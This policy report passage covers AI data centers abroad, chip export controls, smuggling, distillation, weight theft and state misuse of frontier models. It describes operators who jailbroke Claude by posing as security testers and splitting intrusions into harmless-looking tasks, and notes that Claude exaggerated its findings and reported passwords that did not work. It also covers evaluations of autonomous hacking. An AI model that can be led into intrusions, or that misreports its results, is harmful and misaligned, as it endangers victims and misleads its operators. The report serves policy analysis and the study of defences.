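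Construction has also moved in stages. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, 4 percent of the planned 5-gigawatt campus, were due in 2026. Most of the campus, including the later phases that the Emirates are redesigning, was still only planned that year, so both governments have time to change the terms.

### What could go wrong

The Gulf agreements involve all four of the risks that Brookings identifies in building frontier data centers abroad: theft, the host state's law, dependency and physical exposure.

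Theft is the broadest of these risks because it includes intrusions in which nothing is taken. A foreign intelligence service with covert access to a data center could watch what users do, sabotage the equipment or tamper with a model that other people rely on. The most valuable targets are the sites where companies develop new models. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that the Gulf is a particular worry because its governments have close ties to China. The Diffusion Rule tried to reduce this risk by examining operators' owners and staff, and a bilateral agreement could do the same.

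A host government can also demand access openly. It may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates, even if the building is American-owned. An operator could then face an order from Abu Dhabi that American law forbids it to obey. The tech industry group NetChoice cites this risk as a reason to build in the United States, where the Constitution guarantees due process before the government can seize property. Building in an allied country instead helps only partly, since close allies also have surveillance laws and rules about keeping data in the country.

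Brookings is concerned that host states could gain leverage over American decisions, because moving a data center would cost so much. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, offer the same leverage to allies as a reason to become hosts. They compare it to the power of OPEC, the group of oil exporters, and suggest that even a single-digit share of the world's computing could be enough to do real harm if a country could credibly threaten to switch it off. A coalition that recruits members with this promise would be giving them the leverage that concerns Brookings.

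The host also depends on the supplier. Operators replace chips and servers every three to six years, and a model falls behind without updates from its developer. If the Emirates seized a cluster during a dispute, it would still be useful, but it would lose value every month and they would have no obvious way to replace it. This dependence is common. In the index in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), over three-fifths of national AI projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The Emirates and Japan together account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed spending, but both still depend on American suppliers.

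This mutual dependence makes a sudden break less likely, but it doesn't protect the data centers from missiles. The Emirates' need for Nvidia chips gives an Iranian commander no reason to hold back, and an attack would harm both partners at once.

### Which work could go where

Brookings has asked which workloads can go where but has not yet answered. Its August 2026 paper, which Google's philanthropic arm helped fund, began a nine-month project to develop a framework.

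The Diffusion Rule already set out fairly completely where different kinds of AI work could be done. Training the largest models would stay with the United States and its close partners. Inference could happen in most of the world, and the model weights could be sent there too if a trusted company ran a secure site. Limited fine-tuning could also happen abroad, so a foreign bank, for example, could adapt a model to its own work.

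That division follows the economics, since training depends much less on location than inference does. But the boundary between training and inference has become harder to justify. Developers run their models to test ideas and produce material for the next generation of models, and Brookings treats this research inference as part of frontier development. Under the rule, a company could have done much of its research inference in a country where it was not allowed to train the resulting model. McKinsey expects inference to use more energy than training from 2027, though the Electric Power Research Institute and the research group Epoch AI consider the trend unclear.

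A better division would be based on what the operator uses the machines for and how quickly the work could move. A site in Abu Dhabi is a reasonable place to serve an older model to customers in the Gulf, but a bad place to do research on an unreleased model, even if that research uses the chips only for inference. A regulator could check how a site is used only with access to the operator's records, so the Diffusion Rule's reporting clauses matter more than its caps.

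Egan draws a different line, between "frontier" computing, which would stay with the United States and its closest allies, and "subfrontier" computing for partners elsewhere. But according to the report, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by half about every eight months, or to one-eighth in two years. Two years from now, a cluster one-eighth the size of today's largest could therefore train a model as good as today's frontier models. The leaders would have better models by then, but anything dangerous about today's models would still be dangerous.

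### The case for building abroad

Building everything in the United States would avoid much of this, if there were enough power. In 2024, new American power projects above 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months for approval to connect to the grid, then another 35 months to start operating, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. A data center in Northern Virginia may wait up to seven years for its own connection. Large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers of gas turbines, is sold out through 2028.

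The financial model behind the country ranking assumes that a large cloud company builds a 100-megawatt data center on undeveloped land with its own cash. The site uses GB200 chips and runs for 12 years, after which it still has some value. In the base case, customers pay $10 an hour per GB200 and use the chips 70 percent of the time, which makes the American site worth about $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much of that value different setbacks would remove.

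| Change at the American site | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening 12 months late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Opening 6 months late | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Opening 3 months late | $178 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60 percent of it | $172 million |

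Cheap energy is a limited advantage because electricity generally costs these American sites less than a tenth of their revenue. Most of the money goes into chips and servers, which cost about the same everywhere. A country can therefore compete mainly by getting data centers running quickly. The model assumes that a project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

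Before the war, this gave the Emirates an advantage of 3.5 percent over the United States, a small margin for a model with so many assumptions. Raising revenue by 5 percent would increase a site's value by about 8.5 percent, so an error in the assumed price of computing could affect a site's estimated value more than the choice between Texas and Abu Dhabi.

The model shows that American companies would have good reason to build abroad if projects at home slowed down, though it does not show that they should prefer the Gulf. With an extra year of delay, the United States falls from second place to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, India and Canada. If its typical project were nine months faster, the United States would rank first. Speeding up at home is therefore an alternative to building abroad, and some states have managed it. The Abilene site, for example, got its first permit for gas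 turbines within two weeks of applying.

Other states may go the opposite way as opposition to data centers grows. In April 2026, President Trump issued two determinations to support the grid and large energy projects under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry toward national needs. Sofi (2026), in *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout*, discusses them alongside the political limits on new power for data centers. Federal support can help pay for transformers, but it cannot create local support for a data center. Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, suggests that companies may look to Latin America for a more accommodating environment.

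Duncan and colleagues, writing in Just Security in November 2026, propose global partnerships and call on technology companies and elected officials to rebuild trust in AI at home. Rebuilding trust is essential because if Americans object to data centers over electricity bills or lost jobs, people in the host country may soon do the same. Partnerships could spread the burden more fairly, but they would be a poor way for the industry to avoid a domestic debate it is losing.

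### Keeping customers from China

The other argument for building abroad is that China will supply the countries that America refuses. Egan argues that whoever provides the world's computing will influence the rules for using it, and that American leadership can crowd out Chinese technology. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) makes a similar case for the Gulf. Data centers there would use American technology and serve customers in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia, where China is promoting its own AI systems. The institute wants each Gulf state to build quickly and connect its network to its neighbors' later, because waiting for a regional consensus could stop all progress.

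For now, China has few chips to offer. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite estimates that its AI chip production was probably only 1 to 4 percent of America's in 2025, and they expect 1 to 2 percent in 2026. China needs those chips itself. A government that threatens to buy Chinese chips unless Washington approves half a million from Nvidia is therefore mostly bluffing, and American negotiators could ask for more in return. Chinese companies can still win customers with models that run on other hardware, and their chip production may grow. Competition from China is thus a much better reason to build lasting partnerships than to approve a particular deal quickly.

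The CNAS and Carnegie Endowment papers differ on who those partners should be. Egan's six priority countries are the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, India, Australia and Britain. Egan would continue the Gulf projects, with safeguards to prevent either country from overtaking the United States in computing. Australia and Britain would be partners for frontier work, because they already share sensitive military technology with the United States through the AUKUS pact.

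Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would also work with the Gulf, but they want most of the expansion to happen in democracies. They argue that Gulf data centers can't meet other countries' privacy rules and are too far from Asian customers for services that need instant answers. The region may also lack the electricity, since its six monarchies generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States. The United States, its allies and India together generate nearly three times as much as the United States alone.

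Still, those allies cannot simply turn that electricity into data centers. Germany has plenty of power stations but comes last in the model because connecting to its grid takes so long. Gulf governments can order their utilities to move faster, which many democratic governments currently cannot do. At a Carnegie Endowment event in May, Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress also cited the region's capital and energy as assets for large-scale construction (Bhakta 2026). Some reliance on the Gulf is therefore hard to avoid while the democracies speed up. A limit on how much of a company's computing can be in one country, like the 7 percent in the Diffusion Rule, would stop a temporary reliance from becoming permanent.

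### Digital embassies

A host state could remove some of the legal risk by giving up part of its authority over a data center. This is the idea behind a digital embassy, a set of servers in one country that operates partly under another country's law. Under the best-known arrangement, agreed in 2017, Estonia keeps backups of important government databases in Luxembourg, whose officials may not enter the protected premises without Estonia's permission.

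To set one up, the two governments first agree on which rooms, machines and data the arrangement covers. The host promises not to search them, seize them or order the operator to disclose what they contain. The guest state's law then governs the data, and the guest can hold the encryption keys so that it doesn't rely entirely on the host's promise. The governments also have to agree on who may repair the machines, who investigates crimes committed with them and what happens to everything covered if relations break down.

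The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consulting firm Bain, proposes a global framework for such agreements. The forum considers complete self-sufficiency in AI unrealistic for most countries, so it presents digital embassies as a way to use computing abroad without giving up control. In the Gulf, Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets foreign customers' data stay under foreign law, and Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would create several kinds of data embassy.

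This arrangement would be harder to apply to frontier models than to Estonia's land records. Model weights usually belong to a company, so the United States would have to extend a form of state protection to private property and decide what it wanted in return. It might also have to accept responsibility for what customers did with the model inside the protected site. The host would be allowing a powerful system to run on its territory with little ability to inspect it. A government that hopes to gain influence by hosting AI may not want to give up control over the site, since that control is its main source of influence.

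Even a perfectly drafted data embassy agreement would address only one of the four risks Brookings identifies. The host country would still control the roads, water and power lines, and could use that control to shut the site down. The agreement would not stop espionage, and Bahrain's law did not protect its data centers from drones.

Digital embassies look more promising for backups. They offer a legal way around data residency rules. If the Emirates recognized a site in Finland as legally their own, an Emirati bank could keep an encrypted copy of its records there. This would need far fewer chips than a training cluster, and neither government would have to trust the other with a frontier model.

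## Keeping advanced AI from China: chips, copying and theft

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese developers can still buy some chips under license, smuggle them or rent them in other countries. They can also train their own models on American models' answers or steal the American models' weights. In 2026 the Trump administration approved large chip sales to Chinese companies while prosecuting smugglers and, from November, restricting rentals.

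### Licensed sales

The H200 is an Nvidia chip one generation older than the Blackwell chips, which China still can't legally buy. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider applications case by case. Exporters had to have the chips independently tested in the United States. For each product, they also could not send China more than half the computing power they sold to American customers. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so bringing them to the United States for testing also let the government collect a 25 percent tariff.

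By the end of May 2026 the bureau had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to House committee records described in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send. Tencent was to get 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after they got their licenses. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

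Far fewer chips reached China than the United States approved. The license records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. It let in the first H200s in August under its own import licenses, but required each company to keep most of the chips the United States allowed it to buy outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

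In early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so Washington had already allowed their export. Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company's interim chief executive gave no reason, and that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is only 80,000 chips, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sales or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

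A bigger legal trade involves weaker chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules. At list price, the orders are worth more than $35 billion. That is almost 15 times Nvidia's licensed sales in the October quarter, although the figure counts orders rather than deliveries.

### Smuggling

A smuggler usually needs a buyer in a country where the chips are legal. The buyer orders servers, declares that they will stay there, and sends them on. Singapore has investigated whether Megaspeed, a local company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that the American investigation began in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped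 selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

Nobody knows how many chips get through. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Court cases give a minimum. According to the joint statement, there have been 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. In the biggest known case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. An eight-chip H200 server cost roughly $300,000 in China in late 2025. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 65,000 chips. A single developer with all of them could perform 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold, in about six weeks.

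Even smuggling that is small by the chip industry's standards can support a frontier model. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips that the United States bans from sale in China.

Enforcement raises the price. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for that eight-chip server, about three times as much as a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips. American enforcement accounts for only part of that increase, because demand has also grown and Beijing has imposed its own limits on imports.

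### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can train a model without owning chips by renting a cluster in Malaysia, for example, sending its code and data there, and downloading the finished weights. American controls covered the sale of chips but generally not remote access to them. According to Financial Times reporting that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models in Southeast Asia. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to extend the controls to remote access, but it has not become law.

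The administration acted by regulation instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data center that later takes on such customers also needs a license. Data centers already serving such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

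The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so a data center reaches the limit with around 760 of them. A cluster of that size would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. Data centers networked to work together count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a training run across several buildings.

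An obvious weak point in the rule is its exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for each user. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has a good reason to rent large numbers of chips for recommendations and could use the same chips for training. A data center operator would notice only if it monitored what its customer was running. Customers can also hide behind shell companies, so the rule requires data centers to check who ultimately owns them. The rule's effect also depends on how many license applications the bureau approves, since it will review them case by case, and its record on the H200 suggests it could approve many.

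Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license regardless of the customer, because the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if exporters file reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under the export controls. Malaysia says it "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls" (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*), but it now faces much the same second-tier treatment that the administration criticized in the Diffusion Rule.

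Renting is probably the biggest of the three ways to get advanced chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). At the October quarter's rate, licensed sales to China would bring in less than $10 billion a year. The forecast may include lost sales to customers who have no Chinese business but don't want the paperwork, though the difference between the two figures is large enough to allow for that.

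It is less clear who runs the policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

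### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends a large set of questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher displays. The developer then trains its own model, the student, to predict those answers word by word. Training gradually adjusts the student's weights until it gives similar answers to questions outside the set. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller ones that are cheaper to run. An outsider can do it with only a customer account, and can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts.

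DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 shows how much a model can gain from training on a stronger model's output. The company took an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters and trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had helped produce. The trained model solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a difficult American math competition at the first attempt, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Alibaba model by trial and error, without examples from R1, it reached only 47 percent.

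Distillation works much less well when the student is weak or the questions are narrow. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the imitations impressive, but more careful tests showed that they had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style and had gained little on tasks the training examples didn't cover. A developer therefore needs a good model of its own before it can copy much from someone else's, and it needs chips both to build that model and to train it on the copied answers. Distillation doesn't reveal the teacher's weights or how its developer built it, so it is of limited help in building a model better than the teacher.

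### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a company can't catch this sort of copying just by looking for heavy users.

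Other American developers reported similar campaigns. In April the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models on an industrial scale.

The Chinese government rejected the White House's accusation as groundless, and its embassy in Washington complained of unjustified suppression of Chinese companies. DeepSeek had given a more specific answer to earlier suspicions about its use of OpenAI's models when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. The company said it had not deliberately trained on those models' answers, but that the web pages it had collected contained many of them. That is plausible, since the web contains a lot of AI-written text, but it would not explain fraudulent Claude accounts.

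Anthropic can see who used its service and what they asked, but not what they did with the answers, and outsiders can't check its records. Sixteen million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's own experiment, so MiniMax in particular could have learned a great deal. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number in that experiment. They could have helped with a particular skill but can't account for most of what DeepSeek's models do.

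Anthropic calls the practice industrial espionage but wants Congress to clarify that it is illegal, which suggests the present law is uncertain. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously approved a bill on the subject. Developers can meanwhile verify customers more strictly, share information about suspicious accounts and hide their models' reasoning, though some of this will inconvenience honest customers. None of it can stop distillation entirely while the models are on sale, because distillation uses the same answers that customers pay for.

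### Stealing the weights

A thief who gets the weights can remove the model's safeguards. Chip controls would limit how many people could use the stolen copy, but they wouldn't stop a small team of hackers from using it. Two eight-chip H200 servers, each with about 1.1 terabytes of memory, could run a one-terabyte model.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out five security levels, each intended to stop most attacks by a certain kind of opponent:

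| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
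| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for China. A government that spent $10 million to obtain frontier weights would get them for a small fraction of what they cost to produce.

There is little public information on which level each laboratory has reached. When Anthropic introduced stricter security for its most capable models in May 2025, it said the measures were not meant to stop sophisticated state attackers or sophisticated insiders, so they fall short of level 4. According to *America's Endangered AI* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, Anthropic requires several employees, each with a separate key, to approve access to its most sensitive weights.

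IAPS concluded that the AI data centers now being built are not on track to resist advanced state attackers. Some attackers can work out encryption keys from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, and others can tamper with cables or cooling equipment before anyone installs it. IAPS also expects companies to spend too little on security, because they would bear only part of the harm a theft does to the country. Most companies have no duty to report a theft. OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker had no link to a foreign government.

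The government's rules on protecting model weights have become weaker. The November regulation repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights. The Commerce Department had never enforced the rule, so the repeal had no immediate effect, but nothing has replaced its limits on how fast data could leave a server holding weights. However, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, contains an order on protecting models.

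### Insiders and intruders

Employees can take knowledge that the systems guarding a model's weights don't protect. Requiring several people to approve access to the weights, for example, would not have stopped Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. Prosecutors charged Ding in 2024 with stealing more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets about the company's chips and infrastructure for the benefit of Chinese companies, and a jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

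The same is true of a more recent case. On October 9, 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (October 2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had gained access to model weights.

That month the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer details, but said that no weights, source code or conversations with Claude were exposed, as eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026). Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty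 program, which Cathedral disputes. The intrusion is therefore weak evidence of how well Anthropic protects Claude's weights. But a foreign intelligence service would find salary records and internal messages very useful for deciding which employees to bribe or blackmail.

*America's Endangered AI* proposes binding minimum controls on how frontier laboratories store model weights and what insiders can access. It supports this with a catalog of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and theft between 1995 and 2024. The catalog includes only cases in which American defenses failed, so it can't show how good those defenses are on average. But the cases show that Chinese agencies have persisted for decades, and a laboratory has to assume they will try more than once.

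### Could stricter controls hold a lead?

Anthropic argues that if the United States and its allies cut off China's illicit access to computing power and its distillation of American models, they may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It estimates that American models are now at least several months ahead. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed* also puts the current lead at "mere months". Anthropic has a commercial stake in these controls, and it presents the 12-to-24-month figure as part of a scenario without showing how it arrived at it.

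The figure can be roughly checked. A study cited by Anthropic estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much AI computing as China under stricter controls. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing needed for a given ability has halved about every eight months. If each country devoted the same share of its computing to its largest training run, a Chinese developer would need to wait about three and a half halvings, or 28 months, to match an American model. If China concentrated its chips so that its largest run used four times as large a share as the American one, the wait would be about a year.

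This makes 12 to 24 months believable as an effect of computing alone. But the estimate leaves out leaked ideas, published research and talented engineers, which all help a follower catch up sooner. It also assumes that the controls work well, yet the H200 approvals alone would have added hundreds of thousands of chips to China's supply if Beijing had let them in.

Opponents of the controls, including Huang, argue that they deprive American companies of a huge market and push China to become self-sufficient sooner. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programs years before 2022 and still can't make advanced chips in large numbers. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. This is strong evidence that China is far behind, but it doesn't show whether the controls have sped up its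 progress. Huawei's output could be growing quickly even if Nvidia's is growing faster. And a government that already wanted its own chip industry may try harder once it can't buy advanced American chips.

The related claim that selling chips to China would keep it dependent was partly tested when Washington offered the H200 and Beijing limited imports. According to a July report in The Information, Chinese officials were prepared to allow fewer than 200,000 for training models, and wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference. On those terms, China gets American chips for the work its own chips do worst, while Chinese chipmakers keep a protected market for the rest. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, said that American chips would have a "huge, really huge" impact and dismissed the idea that importing them would slow self-sufficiency. Executives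 who want to buy American chips have a reason to say that imports won't slow self-sufficiency, but Beijing's behavior supports the claim.

The case for selling H200s to keep China dependent is therefore weak. Selling less powerful chips is easier to justify, because Nvidia earns far more from them and they are less useful for training a frontier model. But they can still run one, and three million graphics cards would let Chinese companies serve a great many customers with any model they had distilled or stolen. The value of the chip controls therefore depends partly on how well American laboratories protect their models.

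## State use of frontier models against other states

A government can use an American frontier model against another country by opening an account, without having to steal the model. Since 2025, AI companies have described several cases in which groups linked to governments did this for spying or propaganda. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, because only they can see what their customers asked.

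### Espionage with Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organizations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

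People chose the targets. Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, stopping for human approval at a few points, such as before breaking in and before taking data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At that ratio, one operator could run more than 20 intrusions at once. This scale matters more than the techniques, since the group mostly used ordinary open-source tools.

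Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators posed as employees of security firms testing defenses, and gave Claude small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities.

Anthropic's report names no victims and does not explain how the company linked the group to the Chinese state. It also omits the technical traces that other security teams could use to look for the same intruders, and several researchers criticized this at the time. Anthropic inferred that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work from the pace and pattern of requests, but did not show the calculation, and it has an interest in showing both that its model is powerful and that its staff catch misuse. Still, the report includes details that are unflattering to Claude, which often exaggerated its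 findings, reported passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as a discovery. The general account is believable, but the 80 to 90 percent figure is a rough estimate.

Anthropic has since reported more cases. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) describes one, a Russia-linked campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defense organizations. The activity matched that of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. This time Anthropic published technical traces, but it did not disclose how much misuse it detects overall. Chinese military researchers also used Claude to write 16 tools for suppressing Taiwan's air defenses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*.

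*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes only one case of misuse involving Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, and that was a distillation case. Tighter access may have kept attackers away from these models, or the attackers who did get access may have been better at hiding their misuse.

### Influence operations with ChatGPT

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes how both used seemingly independent people or organizations to spread their messages.

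The Russian group controlled the Social Research Center, supposedly a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The center employed local people who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and some of it seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

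The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, but mostly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In one case they claimed to have posed as a Peruvian education authority and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose memory divides Ukrainians and Poles. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. OpenAI rated the operation's impact at 5 out of 6, the first time it had disrupted an operation at that level, but warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

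The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, generally about the conflict with the United States, in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The group also produced batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone noticed.

OpenAI did not attribute either campaign to a government. It found signs that the Russian group was connected to an organization that reportedly succeeded the influence network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. The Iranian operation looked like the work of a firm for hire. A state that uses contractors can more easily deny involvement and avoid being held responsible.

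AI's contribution was fairly modest. A fake research center with real employees could have done most of this without AI in 2015. OpenAI concluded that the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

### How quickly hacking ability has grown

There is more reason to worry about cyberattacks, because models have become much better at them since 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures this ability with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into and take over without human help.

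Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from the public because of its cyber abilities. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic therefore decided who got a head start, and nearly all the partners it named at launch were American.

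AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model completed 16. But the network was small and weakly defended, nobody was monitoring it, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms.

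OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched that result. A newer version of Mythos Preview then doubled it to 6 of 10, and solved a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 tries, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

AISI spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research and, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, has no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. The times and costs in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

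| Model | Simulated network | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

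These are small samples. At the 95 percent confidence level, 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74 percent, and 3 in 10 with a rate as high as 65 percent. Even at those limits, GPT-6.2 Astra did better on a hard network than the first Mythos Preview did on an easy one seven months earlier.

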